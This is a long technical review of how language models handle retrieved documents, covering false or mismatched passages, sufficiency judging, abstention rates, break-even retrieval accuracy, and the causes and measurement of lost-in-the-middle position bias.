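The 21.0% is probably a low estimate for harder questions. The models already knew the answers, so both the correct passage and their own knowledge contradicted the false passage. Jeripity Venkata reports from earlier work that models tend to prefer whichever of two conflicting passages agrees with what they already know, which wouldn't help with a fact they don't know. On the other hand, the models were fairly small and had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't write out reasoning that might have reconciled the passages. The team didn't test the two much stronger models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, that it used to screen the questions.

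An accurate document can also mislead a model if it doesn't apply to the question. For example, a question might ask for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, when it was $9, and the retrieved passage might correctly give the $10 that applied a year later. Models given only such a passage chose the wrong answer in 29.3% of cases, compared with 0.9% when they also had the correct passage. When Wang and colleagues asked directly whether such a passage applied to the question, the models recognised the mismatch in only 62.4% of cases. Even in those cases, the models chose the wrong answer 20.3% of the time when they had only the mismatched passage.

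### Judging whether the documents are enough

A retrieved document can be relevant to a question without containing the answer. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question asking which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining what causes the error is relevant, but it doesn't answer the question because it doesn't mention a laboratory.

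*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient for a question if some plausible answer follows from the information in it. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a confident false passage can be sufficient. A system can therefore judge sufficiency without knowing the correct answer, but a sufficiency check can't catch factual errors. A context that contradicts itself, or leaves open which of two answers applies, is insufficient. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

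The team used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, as the judge. They prompted it to list the smaller questions that an answer depends on, answer each from the documents, and then give a verdict of 1 or 0. On 115 examples that people had labelled, its verdicts were right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for checking whether the accepted answer appeared in the text.

### Answering instead of abstaining

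If neither the documents nor the weights contain the answer, the model should abstain, meaning that it should decline to answer or report that the information is missing. On the 52 of those 115 examples with insufficient context, the models often answered wrongly instead:

| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
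| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |

A single answer changes these percentages by almost two points, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. But wrong answers were common enough across the table to show a real problem. On larger sets of questions, every model also often answered wrongly when the context was insufficient.

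Adding documents may itself make a model less likely to abstain. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. They suggest that any context raises the model's confidence. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because the questions for which retrieval finds too little may also be harder.

A model that always abstains when the context is insufficient would withhold many correct answers. On the larger sets, the strongest models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, because they knew the answer, guessed between two options, or needed the documents only to fill a gap in what they knew. Joren and colleagues combined the judgment of whether the context was sufficient with the model's own estimate of its confidence, and had the model abstain when the combined score was too low. Among the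 questions the model still answered, the share it got right rose by 2% to 10%.

Later work has found no easy fix. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which covers 20 datasets, found that larger models abstained no better than smaller ones. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model's answer accuracy fell from 57.9% to 24.5% after it was trained to abstain whenever the documents didn't state the answer, although the benchmark also rewards correct answers from the model's weights, which this training discourages. Even without such training, models can abstain when they should answer. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a large open model that writes out long reasoning before it answers abstained on 12% of the questions for which it had enough information.

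Telling a model to abstain helps when evidence is missing, but much less when the evidence is false. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) studied small models that abstained reliably when the answer was absent. The same models answered in up to 74% of cases when the context contained a fluent but wrong passage that seemed to answer the question.

Tests of abstention also depend on correct labels. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) describes a question labelled unanswerable for which 27 systems had retrieved relevant passages. A good retriever may find an answer that the labellers missed, and the model is then marked wrong for giving it.

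An agent can also search again. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* describes a request for the specifications of the server used in a project. The project's documents give only the server's ID, and a system that searches once stops there. An agent can use the ID to search a second database. This is a company's description of its own product, but the logic is sound, since retrieved documents are often insufficient only because the system has not yet searched in the right place.

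### How many documents must be right?

Whether retrieval helps overall depends on how often it returns correct documents. Take an invented example. A model answers 70% of questions correctly alone, 95% with a correct document and 40% with a wrong one. If a share p of the documents is correct, its accuracy with retrieval is

0.95p + 0.40(1 − p)

Accuracy with retrieval equals the model's 70% accuracy without documents when p = 0.30/0.55, meaning about 55% of the retrieved documents are correct. Retrieval helps above that share and hurts below it. For example, accuracy is 84% when 80% of the documents are correct and 62% when 40% are.

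The break-even share, meaning the share of retrieved documents that must be correct for the model to do as well as it does alone, is (a − w)/(c − w), where a is the model's accuracy alone, c its accuracy with a correct document and w its accuracy with a wrong one. In *ClashEval*, GPT-4o scored 46.7% alone and 94.1% with a correct document. *ClashEval* doesn't report w directly, but GPT-4o kept a correct answer against a wrong document 32.7% of the time, which suggests that w is about 15% and the break-even share is roughly 40%. The same estimate is about 29% for Claude Opus, which followed wrong documents less often.

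The share of retrieved documents that must be correct for retrieval to help also varies with the subject. Without retrieval, GPT-4o correctly answered only 8.8% of the news questions but 62.8% of the questions about Olympic records. Even if every wrong document produced a wrong answer, retrieval would improve accuracy on the news questions once 9% of the documents were correct, while the Olympic questions would require 68%.

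The formula assumes that wrong documents are equally likely for questions the model can answer without retrieval and questions it can't. If retrieval fails mainly on obscure questions, which the model would have gotten wrong anyway, wrong documents cause fewer errors than the formula implies.

### Which source should win?

A model that follows retrieved documents can replace outdated knowledge, but it will also repeat the documents' errors. Jeripity Venkata describes models that nearly always follow the context as correctable but vulnerable. If a model relies instead on what it learned in training, it avoids some of those errors but will also reject corrections.

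The case for following retrieved documents is strongest when someone keeps them up to date. A shop that changes its returns policy can update the document the same day, but it can't retrain the model. Readers can also check a document, unlike a fact stored in the model's weights. For recent events, a model loses little accuracy by following the documents, since the models Lai and Huang tested could answer almost none of the questions from their weights alone.

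Resisting a retrieved document makes more sense for well-established facts and unvetted sources. Without any passage, GPT-5.1 could answer about 78% of the questions about events before its cutoff. If a page on the open web contradicts one of those answers, the page may well be wrong. A model that trusts retrieved text can be misled by an honest mistake or by text that someone planted in a page or file.

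An update and an error can look the same to a model. An article that names a new chief executive contradicts the model's weights whether or not the appointment is real. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were hardest to persuade on facts that change over time or are in dispute. Models should be easier to persuade on facts that change, because their weights are most likely to be out of date on those facts.

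A model can decide for each question whether to trust the document or its own knowledge. Wu and colleagues tested a rule that took GPT-4o's confidence with and without the document, ranked each against its confidence on other questions, and kept the answer that ranked higher. On questions where either the model or the document was right, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. However, the model wrongly kept its own answer against a correct document in 8.5% of cases, up from 2.1%. Lai and Huang got a better tradeoff with a prompt that warned of misleading passages and gave priority to the model's knowledge. On events before the cutoff, it restored between 82.5% and 98.9% of the correct answers that the checking prompt had displaced, and accuracy with true passages changed by less than one percentage point.

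Following the documents seems the better default for a curated collection, and a warning of this kind seems worth including when the documents come from the open web. But if the model learned nothing about an event in training, a warning isn't enough, and the model needs a second, independent source to find out that the first one is wrong.

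## Does it matter where in a long input a fact stands?

In the MisleadQA tests, a false passage misled models far more often when it came before the correct passage than when it came after. This is an example of position bias, a change in a model's output caused by where information stands rather than by its content. Much of the research on position bias has examined whether models make worse use of facts in the middle of longer inputs.

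### Moving one document among twenty

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and that could be answered from a paragraph of Wikipedia. They combined the paragraph that answered each question, called the gold document, with 9, 19 or 29 distractors, which were the passages a retriever ranked as most relevant among those without an accepted answer. The inputs averaged about 1,500, 2,900 and 4,400 tokens, with the question at the end. They then moved the gold document to different places in the list and kept the other documents the same. They counted a response as correct if it contained an accepted answer.

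They also asked each question with no documents and with the gold document alone. The table gives the results for 20 documents. The last column is the difference, in percentage points, between the best and worst of the five positions.

| Model | No documents | Gold 1st | Gold 5th | Gold 10th | Gold 15th | Gold 20th | Gold document alone | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1% | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% | 88.3% | 22.0 |
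| LongChat-13B | 35.0% | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 83.4% | 16.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5% | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% | 81.9% | 4.5 |
| Claude 1.3 | 48.3% | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 76.1% | 4.2 |

GPT-3.5's accuracy forms a U when plotted against the fact's position in the input, with the lowest accuracy in the middle. The advantage at the start is called primacy and the advantage at the end is called recency. Both terms come from psychology, where people recalling a list tend to remember its first and last items best. The drop in the middle is usually called "lost in the middle".

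Even in 2023, the size of the effect depended heavily on the model. GPT-3.5 had the drop of more than 20 points that made the paper famous. Claude 1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct lost less than five points between their best and worst positions. LongChat-13B did much better when the fact was at the start of the input but gained little when it was at the end.

GPT-3.5 also did slightly worse with the gold document in tenth place (53.8%) than with no documents (56.1%). With 30 documents, the version with a larger context window fell to 50.5%, compared with 56.0% without documents. Part of the reason may be that the prompt instructed the models to use only the search results, so a model that overlooked the gold document was not supposed to answer from its weights, even if it could have. The other three models stayed above their scores without documents at every position.

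### Checking for simpler explanations

The distractors were ordered by relevance, as in search results, so a model might reasonably have expected the best document to come first. To test this, Liu and colleagues shuffled the distractors and told the models that the order was random. Accuracy fell slightly when the gold document came first and rose slightly when it came later, but the U-shaped pattern remained. It also remained when they replaced the distractors with random Wikipedia passages, although every model then answered more questions correctly.

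A larger window by itself made almost no difference. The GPT-3.5 versions with windows of about 4,000 and 16,000 tokens had almost identical accuracy at each position when the input fit in both. GPT-4, which the team tested on 500 of the questions because of the cost, scored higher than the other models but still did worst when the fact was in the middle of the input.

Model size changed the shape of the curve. Among the Llama 2 models, the 7-billion-parameter model did better only when the fact was near the end of the input, while the 13- and 70-billion models did better when it was near either end. The 13-billion model's gap fell from about 20 points to about 10 after the developer's additional training on instructions and human feedback, while the 70-billion model's curve hardly changed.

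Questions about documents require a model to understand the passages as well as find the right one. Liu and colleagues also ran a second task with almost no language in it. They gave the models a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers and asked for the identifier paired with a particular key, so the model only had to find an exact match and copy what came next. Claude 1.3 did this almost perfectly at every length, but GPT-3.5 and MPT-30B-Instruct again did worst when the pair was in the middle of the list. With 300 pairs, or about 15,000 tokens, the accuracy of the GPT-3.5 version with the larger context window fell to 45.6% at its worst position.

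The same model scored 100% when the key appeared both before and after the list. So it could retrieve pairs from the middle if it had the key before it processed them. Placing the question both before and after the documents made little difference to the document task, perhaps because telling the document that contains the answer from 19 other plausible ones takes more than matching a string.

### Length as a share of the window

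Later studies disagreed about whether the middle was weak at all. Tests with inputs of up to about 6,000 tokens tended to find the effect, while a benchmark with inputs of about 100,000 tokens did not. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, suspected that researchers were measuring length on the wrong scale. They divided it by the size of the model's window:

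relative length = tokens in the input / tokens in the window

An input of 4,000 tokens fills half of an 8,000-token window but only about 3% of a 128,000-token one.

The researchers tested six open models, with context windows of 8,000, 32,000 or 128,000 tokens, on four sets of 100 short puzzles. One puzzle states that Julie is younger than Julian and that Samantha is younger than Julie. A retrieval question asks about something the text states directly, such as whether Julie is younger than Julian. A reasoning question requires combining both statements, such as whether Samantha is younger than Julian. The people are fictional, so the models can't have learned the answers in training. The researchers put the relevant text at the start, in the middle or at the end of irrelevant text, and varied the total input length from 6% to 100% of the context window.

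Primacy is accuracy at the start minus accuracy in the middle, and recency is accuracy at the end minus accuracy in the middle. The lost-in-the-middle score is the sum of the two if both are positive, and zero otherwise. For example, a hypothetical model that scores 90% at the start, 80% in the middle and 95% at the end has a primacy of 10, a recency of 15 and a lost-in-the-middle score of 25. If its accuracy at the start falls to 75%, primacy becomes negative and the score drops to zero, even though the model is no better at using the middle than before.

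When the input filled up to about half of the context window, the models did worst if the relevant text was in the middle. This weakness was greatest at about 25% of the window for reasoning questions and 38% for retrieval questions. Beyond half, accuracy for text at the start fell to the level of the middle or below it, while accuracy for text at the end held up. When the input filled the whole window, accuracy depended on how close the relevant text was to the end. Llama 3 70B, for example, answered reasoning questions best when that text was at the end, less well when it was in the middle, and worst when it was at the start.

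This would explain the conflicting results. An input of 100,000 tokens fills 78% of a 128,000-token window. When the window is that full, poor performance on facts near the start can hide the dip in the middle, so a test that finds no dip doesn't show that position is unimportant.

Veseli and colleagues found the same trend in a more natural test with 100 factual questions. They chose questions that three of the models got wrong on their own but right when given the relevant Wikipedia page, then placed that page among irrelevant ones. The trend was also similar for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, which have the same context window, so the larger model did not avoid it.

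The halfway point is approximate because the tested lengths jump from 38% to 50% and then to 75% of the window, and the relevant text had only three possible positions. The tested models are also older open models with windows of at most 128,000 tokens. It is unknown whether the advantage of placing a fact at the start begins to weaken at 500,000 tokens in a million-token window, or much earlier. A model's window may also be far longer than most of the texts it was trained on.

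Judging by the paired questions, most of the effect of position seems to arise in finding the fact, before the model combines it with anything else. When a model answered the retrieval question correctly, it answered the matching reasoning question correctly 72% to 82% of the time, depending on the model. When it got the retrieval question wrong, that fell to 35% to 52%, where guessing would give 50%. Position also made much less difference to reasoning when retrieval had succeeded. This evidence is correlational, and some of the correct retrieval answers are lucky guesses because the questions were yes-or-no, but the pattern held for all six models.

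### The same test on models of 2026

In October 2026, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, published a version of the 20-document test with newer models and four languages. They used 500 questions per language and put the gold document at positions 0, 4, 9, 14 and 19, counting from zero, so each model answered 2,500 prompts in each language. They scored the answers by exact match. Their measure of position bias is the one in the last column of the earlier table:

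gap = highest accuracy at any position − lowest accuracy at any position

The next table gives the gaps in percentage points for models answering without extended reasoning. The numbers in the Qwen models' names are their parameter counts in billions. DeepSeek-V3.2 has 685 billion parameters and DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion.

| Model | English | Spanish | Chinese | Arabic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
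| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

GPT-5.2's gap of 2.1 points in English is about a tenth of the 22.0 points that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-3.5. The two experiments used different questions and different kinds of distractors, so the models alone don't explain the smaller gap. Most of the newer models still did somewhat better when the document containing the answer was near the start or the end than when it was in the middle.

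Li and colleagues conclude that position bias shrinks as models grow. The table supports this most clearly between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, where the average gap halves. Above that size the average changes little, and DeepSeek-V4 has the same average gap as Qwen3-8B despite having about 200 times as many parameters. In Arabic, the gap mostly grows with model size, from 2.3 points for Qwen3-8B to more than 6 for the two DeepSeek models. GPT-5.2 has small gaps in all four languages, but one model isn't enough to tell whether its size, its training data or something else is responsible.

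Across the eight models, the gap averaged 3.1 points in English, 4.0 in Chinese, and 4.6 in both Arabic and Spanish. An English-only test would have understated how much position affects several of these models. The differences between languages are modest, though, and vary considerably from model to model.

### How small a gap can the measure detect?

The measure is easy to understand, but it can never be negative and will rarely be zero. Even if position had no effect, the five accuracies would differ a little by chance, and the measure uses the two that are furthest apart.

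Suppose that, for any two positions, a model gets one question in ten right at only one of them, with neither position favoured. With 500 questions and five positions, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 2.3 points between the best and worst positions, or less if the model's answers changed less between positions. GPT-5.2's gap of 2.1 points in English is therefore compatible with no position bias, and the English results for models above 8 billion parameters are too close to rank. Gaps of six points or more are harder to attribute to chance. Under the same assumption, the expected gap with the 2,655 questions of the 2023 experiment is only about one point, so even Claude 1.3's gap of 4.2 points probably reflected a real effect.

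The gap also grows with the number of positions tested, because each added position is another chance for an unusually high or low score. A U-shaped curve, a steady decline and a single bad position can all produce the same gap. Engineers would respond to these patterns differently, and they need the accuracy at each position to tell them apart. If accuracy is low only in the middle, moving an important document to either end helps, but if accuracy rises steadily toward the end, moving the document to the start makes the results worse.

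### What thinking fixes

Li and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 as thinking models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Accuracy became more even across positions, and they describe thinking models as "nearly immune" to position bias. That may be too strong for harder cases, because the evidence on documents comes from two models by one company, and both already had small gaps between positions in English on the inputs tested. Thinking also takes more time and tokens, which they acknowledge could make it impractical for applications that need an immediate answer.

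The team compared DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without thinking to find out what thinking fixes. They scored each question from 0 to 5, with one point for each position at which the model answered correctly. The thinking version scored higher on 65 questions. In 38.4% of the cases they classified, the ordinary version had failed to compare or reconcile conflicting information in the documents. In 27.7%, it had cited supporting documents but left out the most relevant one. They found no clear reason for the remaining 33.9%.

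These categories fit the finding that most position effects arise before a model reasons with a fact. A model that writes out its reasoning can list the candidate documents, compare them and return to one it passed over. But the analysis better explains why thinking produces more correct answers than why it makes accuracy vary less with position. A question that the ordinary version misses at all five positions and the thinking version answers at all five would count among the 65, even though position made no difference to either version. The sample also leaves out questions on which thinking did worse, so it can't show what errors thinking introduces.

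### Random documents and short inputs

The 19 other documents in the 2026 test were chosen at random from the same dataset. This makes the test easier than using passages from a retriever, because the model can often find the right document, wherever it is, by a name that appears in none of the others. In 2023, random distractors raised every model's accuracy, but the U-shaped effect of position remained. A stronger model may find the right document so easily that its position makes little difference.

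Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *HELMET*, compared 59 models on several kinds of long input and showed that an easy search task can hide differences between them. In the simplest task, the model had to find one sentence, the "needle", in unrelated essays. In the question-answering tasks, a retriever supplied the distracting passages, and in three of the four sets of questions the passage with the answer appeared at six evenly spaced positions. With 128,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 70B found the needle every time but scored only 56.2% on question answering. Most models scored close to either 100% or zero on the needle task, so the task was little use for comparing them. Scoring equally well at every position on such a task would be weak evidence that a model can use every part of its input when the documents resemble each other.

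The inputs in the 2026 test were also short for current models. Twenty paragraphs come to a few thousand tokens, probably less than 6% of a 128,000-token window, and 6% was the smallest share that Veseli and colleagues tested. The experiment can't show whether models still use the start of the input less well when the window is nearly full. An agent that has collected 100,000 tokens of tool results has a much longer input than any in this test.

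The small English gaps are good evidence that when current large models answer simple questions from short inputs, a document's position matters far less than it did for GPT-3.5. Only a test on long inputs full of similar documents could show whether the same holds there.

### Position inside a real report

In *MGAL*, published in August 2026, Li, Xu and colleagues used much longer and more natural inputs. They built a benchmark from United Nations reports of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in the UN's six official languages. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4, and compared results for the beginning, middle and end of the reports.

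In the word-level task, the models answered multiple-choice questions about one or two numbered paragraphs, such as which year a paragraph gives as the deadline for a UN agenda, and averaged about 73%. In the paragraph-level task, they had to reconstruct missing paragraphs from the surrounding text, and the score measured how closely their wording matched the original. In both tasks the models did best near the beginning and end of the report and worst in the middle. The reports averaged between about 24,000 and 34,000 tokens, which is at most about a quarter of a window of 128,000 tokens or more. Veseli and colleagues had also found the middle weakest in that range.

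The pattern was reversed at sentence level. The team removed 9 or 12 sentences from a report and asked the models to put each one back, using a list that also contained one or two decoys. The models averaged only 21%, and most did best with sentences from the middle. Li, Xu and colleagues caution against reading this as good comprehension of the middle. Sentences at the beginning and end of a UN report tend to share a style of framing and summary, which makes them easy to confuse. Sentences in the middle more often share names and facts with the neighbouring text, so a model can place them by matching words.

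That explanation applies to the other tasks too. The 20-document experiments move the same document to different positions, whereas MGAL compares different passages, so part of its dip in the middle may come from what UN reports contain there, which might be harder paragraphs. MGAL shows that accuracy also varies across the parts of real long documents, but its comparison of beginning, middle and end can't establish how much of the variation is position bias.

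The prompts may also have mattered. They called for a single letter or a list of answers, with no written reasoning, and writing out reasoning is what seemed to even out the curve for the DeepSeek models. Some of the 12 models, such as GPT-5 and Grok 4, may have reasoned internally anyway. The models date from 2025, so newer ones might do better.

One MGAL experiment kept the content fixed. In the sentence task, the instructions and the list of candidate sentences normally came after the report. The team moved them to just after the report's beginning section or to its middle, and left the blanks and correct answers unchanged. Accuracy rose for blanks near the instructions and fell for those further away. In the normal arrangement, the models also left blanks unfilled most often near the beginning of the report, furthest from the instructions.

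In most of these experiments the question comes last, so a fact near the end of the input is also near the question, and either could explain its advantage. Moving the instructions separates the two, and the result suggests that at least part of the apparent advantage of being near the end comes from being near the request. An agent's request often comes near the start of its context, before the tool results. A newly retrieved fact is then at the end of the input but far from the request, an arrangement the standard experiments don't test.

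## Why do language models favour some positions?

GPT-3.5's accuracy varied by 22 points depending on where the answer appeared in the input, and GPT-5.2's by about 2. Both models are transformers, which pass input tokens through a stack of layers. Some explanations attribute position bias to how these layers move information between tokens, and others to what the model learned in training. Researchers have tested these explanations by analysing transformers mathematically, training small models for the purpose, and altering attention in models that were already trained.

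### Five possible causes

A language model learns by predicting each next token, which would be trivial if it could read ahead, so a causal mask stops each token from attending to later ones. This gives early tokens an advantage. In a text of 1,000 tokens, all 1,000 can attend to the first token, but only the last can attend to the last. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) explains that an early token therefore has more opportunities to influence other tokens and so to preserve its own information.

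A residual connection adds each layer's output to the signal a token already carries, instead of replacing that signal. This favours the end of the input because the model predicts the next word from the last position, so the last token's signal can reach the output without passing through attention.

Position encodings give the model each token's position. The ALiBi encoding lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens, so nearby tokens get more weight. Qwen and Llama models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which takes the lists of numbers that attention compares and rotates each one by an angle that depends on its token's position. RoPE can also weaken attention between distant tokens, though much more gradually, so both encodings tend to favour recent tokens.

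Attention sinks are tokens, usually the first few, that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights, and each set must add up to one. A common explanation is that a head with nothing useful to retrieve puts its spare weight on the first token.

The training data could also cause position bias. If the next word usually depends on the last few sentences, a model can learn to favour recent text even if its design treats all positions alike.

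### Four tokens and two layers

An invented example with four tokens shows how the mask and the residual connection can produce a U-shaped pattern. Each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. So token 1 attends only to itself, token 2 gives half its attention to each of the first two tokens, and token 4 gives a quarter to each of the four.

After one layer, the output at token 4 contains an equal quarter of every token, so no position has an advantage. In the second layer, token 4 again takes a quarter from each position, but each position now holds a mixture. Token 1 makes up all of position 1, half of position 2, a third of position 3 and a quarter of position 4. Its share of the final output is therefore

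¼ × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) = 0.52

The same calculation gives the other shares:

- token 2: ¼ × (½ + ⅓ + ¼) = 0.27
- token 3: ¼ × (⅓ + ¼) = 0.15
- token 4: ¼ × ¼ = 0.06

This is primacy, and it comes entirely from the mask.

Now suppose that each layer takes half its output from attention and half from the residual connection. A quarter of the final signal then skips attention in both layers, half goes through attention once, and a quarter goes through it twice. The bottom row of the table is the sum of the three rows above it, weighted by those proportions.

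| Route through the two layers | Weight | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual both times | ¼ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention once | ½ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Attention both times | ¼ | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Total | | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

For example, the total for token 4 is ¼ × 1 + ½ × 0.25 + ¼ × 0.06 = 0.39. The shares now form a U, with the lowest value at token 3.

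Whether the mask and the residual connection produce a U depends on how many layers there are and how strongly each one mixes the tokens. With five layers and the same half-and-half mix, the shares are 0.59, 0.21, 0.11 and 0.10, which is a steady decline. If only a tenth of each layer's output comes from attention, the five layers give shares of 0.13, 0.10, 0.09 and 0.68, which form a U again.

### What the mask does by itself

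Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved a general version of the calculation without residual connections. They allowed attention to be uneven and to depend on the content. For every token j after the first, the share of influence after t layers is at most

C(1 − (j − 1)ε)^t

where C and ε are positive constants smaller than one. As layers are added, this limit falls towards zero, and the first token ends up with all the influence. The reason is that softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, never gives an allowed link a weight of exactly zero. Every token takes a little from the first token in every layer, while the first token takes only from itself.

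The theory also predicts where attention sinks appear. If each token can attend only to a short window of recent tokens, influence still converges on the first token of the whole input, but more slowly. If all tokens can attend to a shared block at the start, influence spreads over that block. Both predictions match earlier experiments by other researchers, who found sinks at those tokens. In other experiments, replacing softmax with a function that can set weights to zero weakened the sinks.

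Position encodings pull influence back towards the end. For a penalty of m per token of distance, as in ALiBi, Wu and colleagues found that influence peaks at a distance of about

x* = t / (e^m − 1)

tokens before the end. With 24 layers and m = 0.1, the peak is about 228 tokens back, and with m = 0.5 it is 37 tokens back. Adding layers moves the peak towards the start, and a stronger penalty moves it towards the end. This formula holds only up to constant factors, but it has a single peak, whereas a U needs two. The prediction for very deep networks doesn't match real models either, because their influence doesn't collapse onto the first token.

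### A U before any training

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, added the residual connection and studied a model whose weights are still random. Such a model has no learned preferences, so on average each token attends evenly to itself and all earlier tokens, as in the four-token example. If M is the table of these even attention weights and I stands for each token keeping its own signal, one layer is

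N = (1 − α)I + αM

where α is the share of the output that comes from attention. Multiplying N by itself once per layer gives the influence of every position on the last output. Chowdhury derived an exact formula for the result. RoPE makes no difference on average at this stage, since rotating random lists of numbers produces equally random lists.

Chowdhury tested the formula on an untrained copy of Qwen2-0.5B, a small 24-layer model, by measuring how much a slight change to each of 2,048 input tokens changed the final output state. The predicted and measured rankings of the positions had a correlation of 0.99, and removing RoPE left the pattern almost unchanged. Influence also followed a U-shaped curve in the trained model. On average over 200 texts, the most influential position had about 1,000 times the influence of the least influential one, up from about 100 times before training. Chowdhury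 calls the pattern a "structural inevitability" of deep models of this kind, but doesn't claim that better training could never overcome it.

The measurements show convincingly that a U can exist before training, but they do much less to explain the U in tests with documents. In the untrained model, the right side of the U is a spike at the last token. That spike can't explain why GPT-3.5 did better with the answer in the 20th document than in the 10th, because both documents are many tokens long and the question comes after them. Chowdhury reports that training widened the spike until it covered the last 10–15% of the input. The part of the U that could help a document near the end therefore came from training.

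Whether the U shape is inevitable also depends on α. In a 24-layer model with α = 0.05 (an invented value), 29% of the final signal comes directly from the last token through the residual connections, since 0.95²⁴ is 0.29. With α = 0.5, that share falls below one part in ten million, and the right side of the U almost disappears. Chowdhury also describes a "dead zone" in the middle that becomes factorially deeper with each layer, but this applies only to influence that goes through attention in every layer. Influence that goes through attention in just one layer spreads evenly over the input, and with α = 0.05 it makes up another 37% of the signal.

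### Measuring the mix in trained models

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, estimated the attention share for each layer of real models by comparing the size of the attention output with that of the signal it is added to. In their theory, the mask shifts influence towards the start of the input, while strong residual connections and encodings that favour nearby tokens shift it towards the end.

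They combined the layers of ten trained models, with 3 to 176 billion parameters, and compared the predicted influence of each position with the measured influence. They measured error as the average distance influence would have to move to turn the predicted curve into the measured one, as a share of the input's length. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the error was 0.62 when they left out the residual connection, 0.60 when they fixed the mix at one half, and 0.09 when they used the estimated mix. Most of the measured curves were broad, and many were U-shaped.

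They also changed the strength of attention in six of the models. In all 24 comparisons, the theory correctly predicted whether primacy and recency would rise or fall. These predictions are better evidence of a cause than a close fit between two curves.

Chowdhury objects that the argument is partly circular, because the estimated mix comes from trained models and so can't separate the effect of the design from the effect of training. Chowdhury is right about the origin of the pattern, although the predictions didn't use any measurements of influence. The results for the five ALiBi models answer part of the objection. For those models, Herasimchyk and colleagues removed the content from the attention scores, leaving only the mask and the distance penalties, and the errors were still between 0.02 and 0.15. They couldn't do the same for models with RoPE, because removing the content would also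 have removed the position signal.

Herasimchyk and colleagues acknowledge that not every transformer must produce a U-shaped pattern of influence, because trained attention could in principle favour the middle. In their three-token counterexample, the third token gives 98% of its attention to the second, and the second gives 99% of its attention to itself. With a moderate amount of mixing, the first, second and third tokens have 0.02, 0.84 and 0.14 of the influence.

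Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, reached a similar conclusion with different mathematics. They treat the layers as a continuous flow and track how the influence of each position changes during training. The mask can amplify the influence of early tokens. The residual connection can carry forward a preference for the end if the model's output already has one, but it doesn't create that preference. Neither effect guarantees a U shape for all weights and all kinds of data. This is consistent with Chowdhury's calculation, which covers only a model with random weights, but it contradicts the idea that the same shape must remain after training.

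In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) tested four models, including Llama 3 8B, mostly on windows of ten words. They found that recency grew from layer to layer while primacy faded, whereas Wu and colleagues' theory of the mask predicts more primacy in deeper models. These results do not necessarily conflict, because Wu and colleagues trace how much of each original token ends up in the last position, while Rahimi and colleagues measure how much the prediction still depends on each position at a given layer. By the last layer, the prediction depends only on the final position, but information from early tokens may already have moved there.

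Scrambling the words hardly changed the curves that Rahimi and colleagues measured. So at least over short stretches of text, the preferences for some positions come from the model and don't depend on what the text means.

### The demands of training

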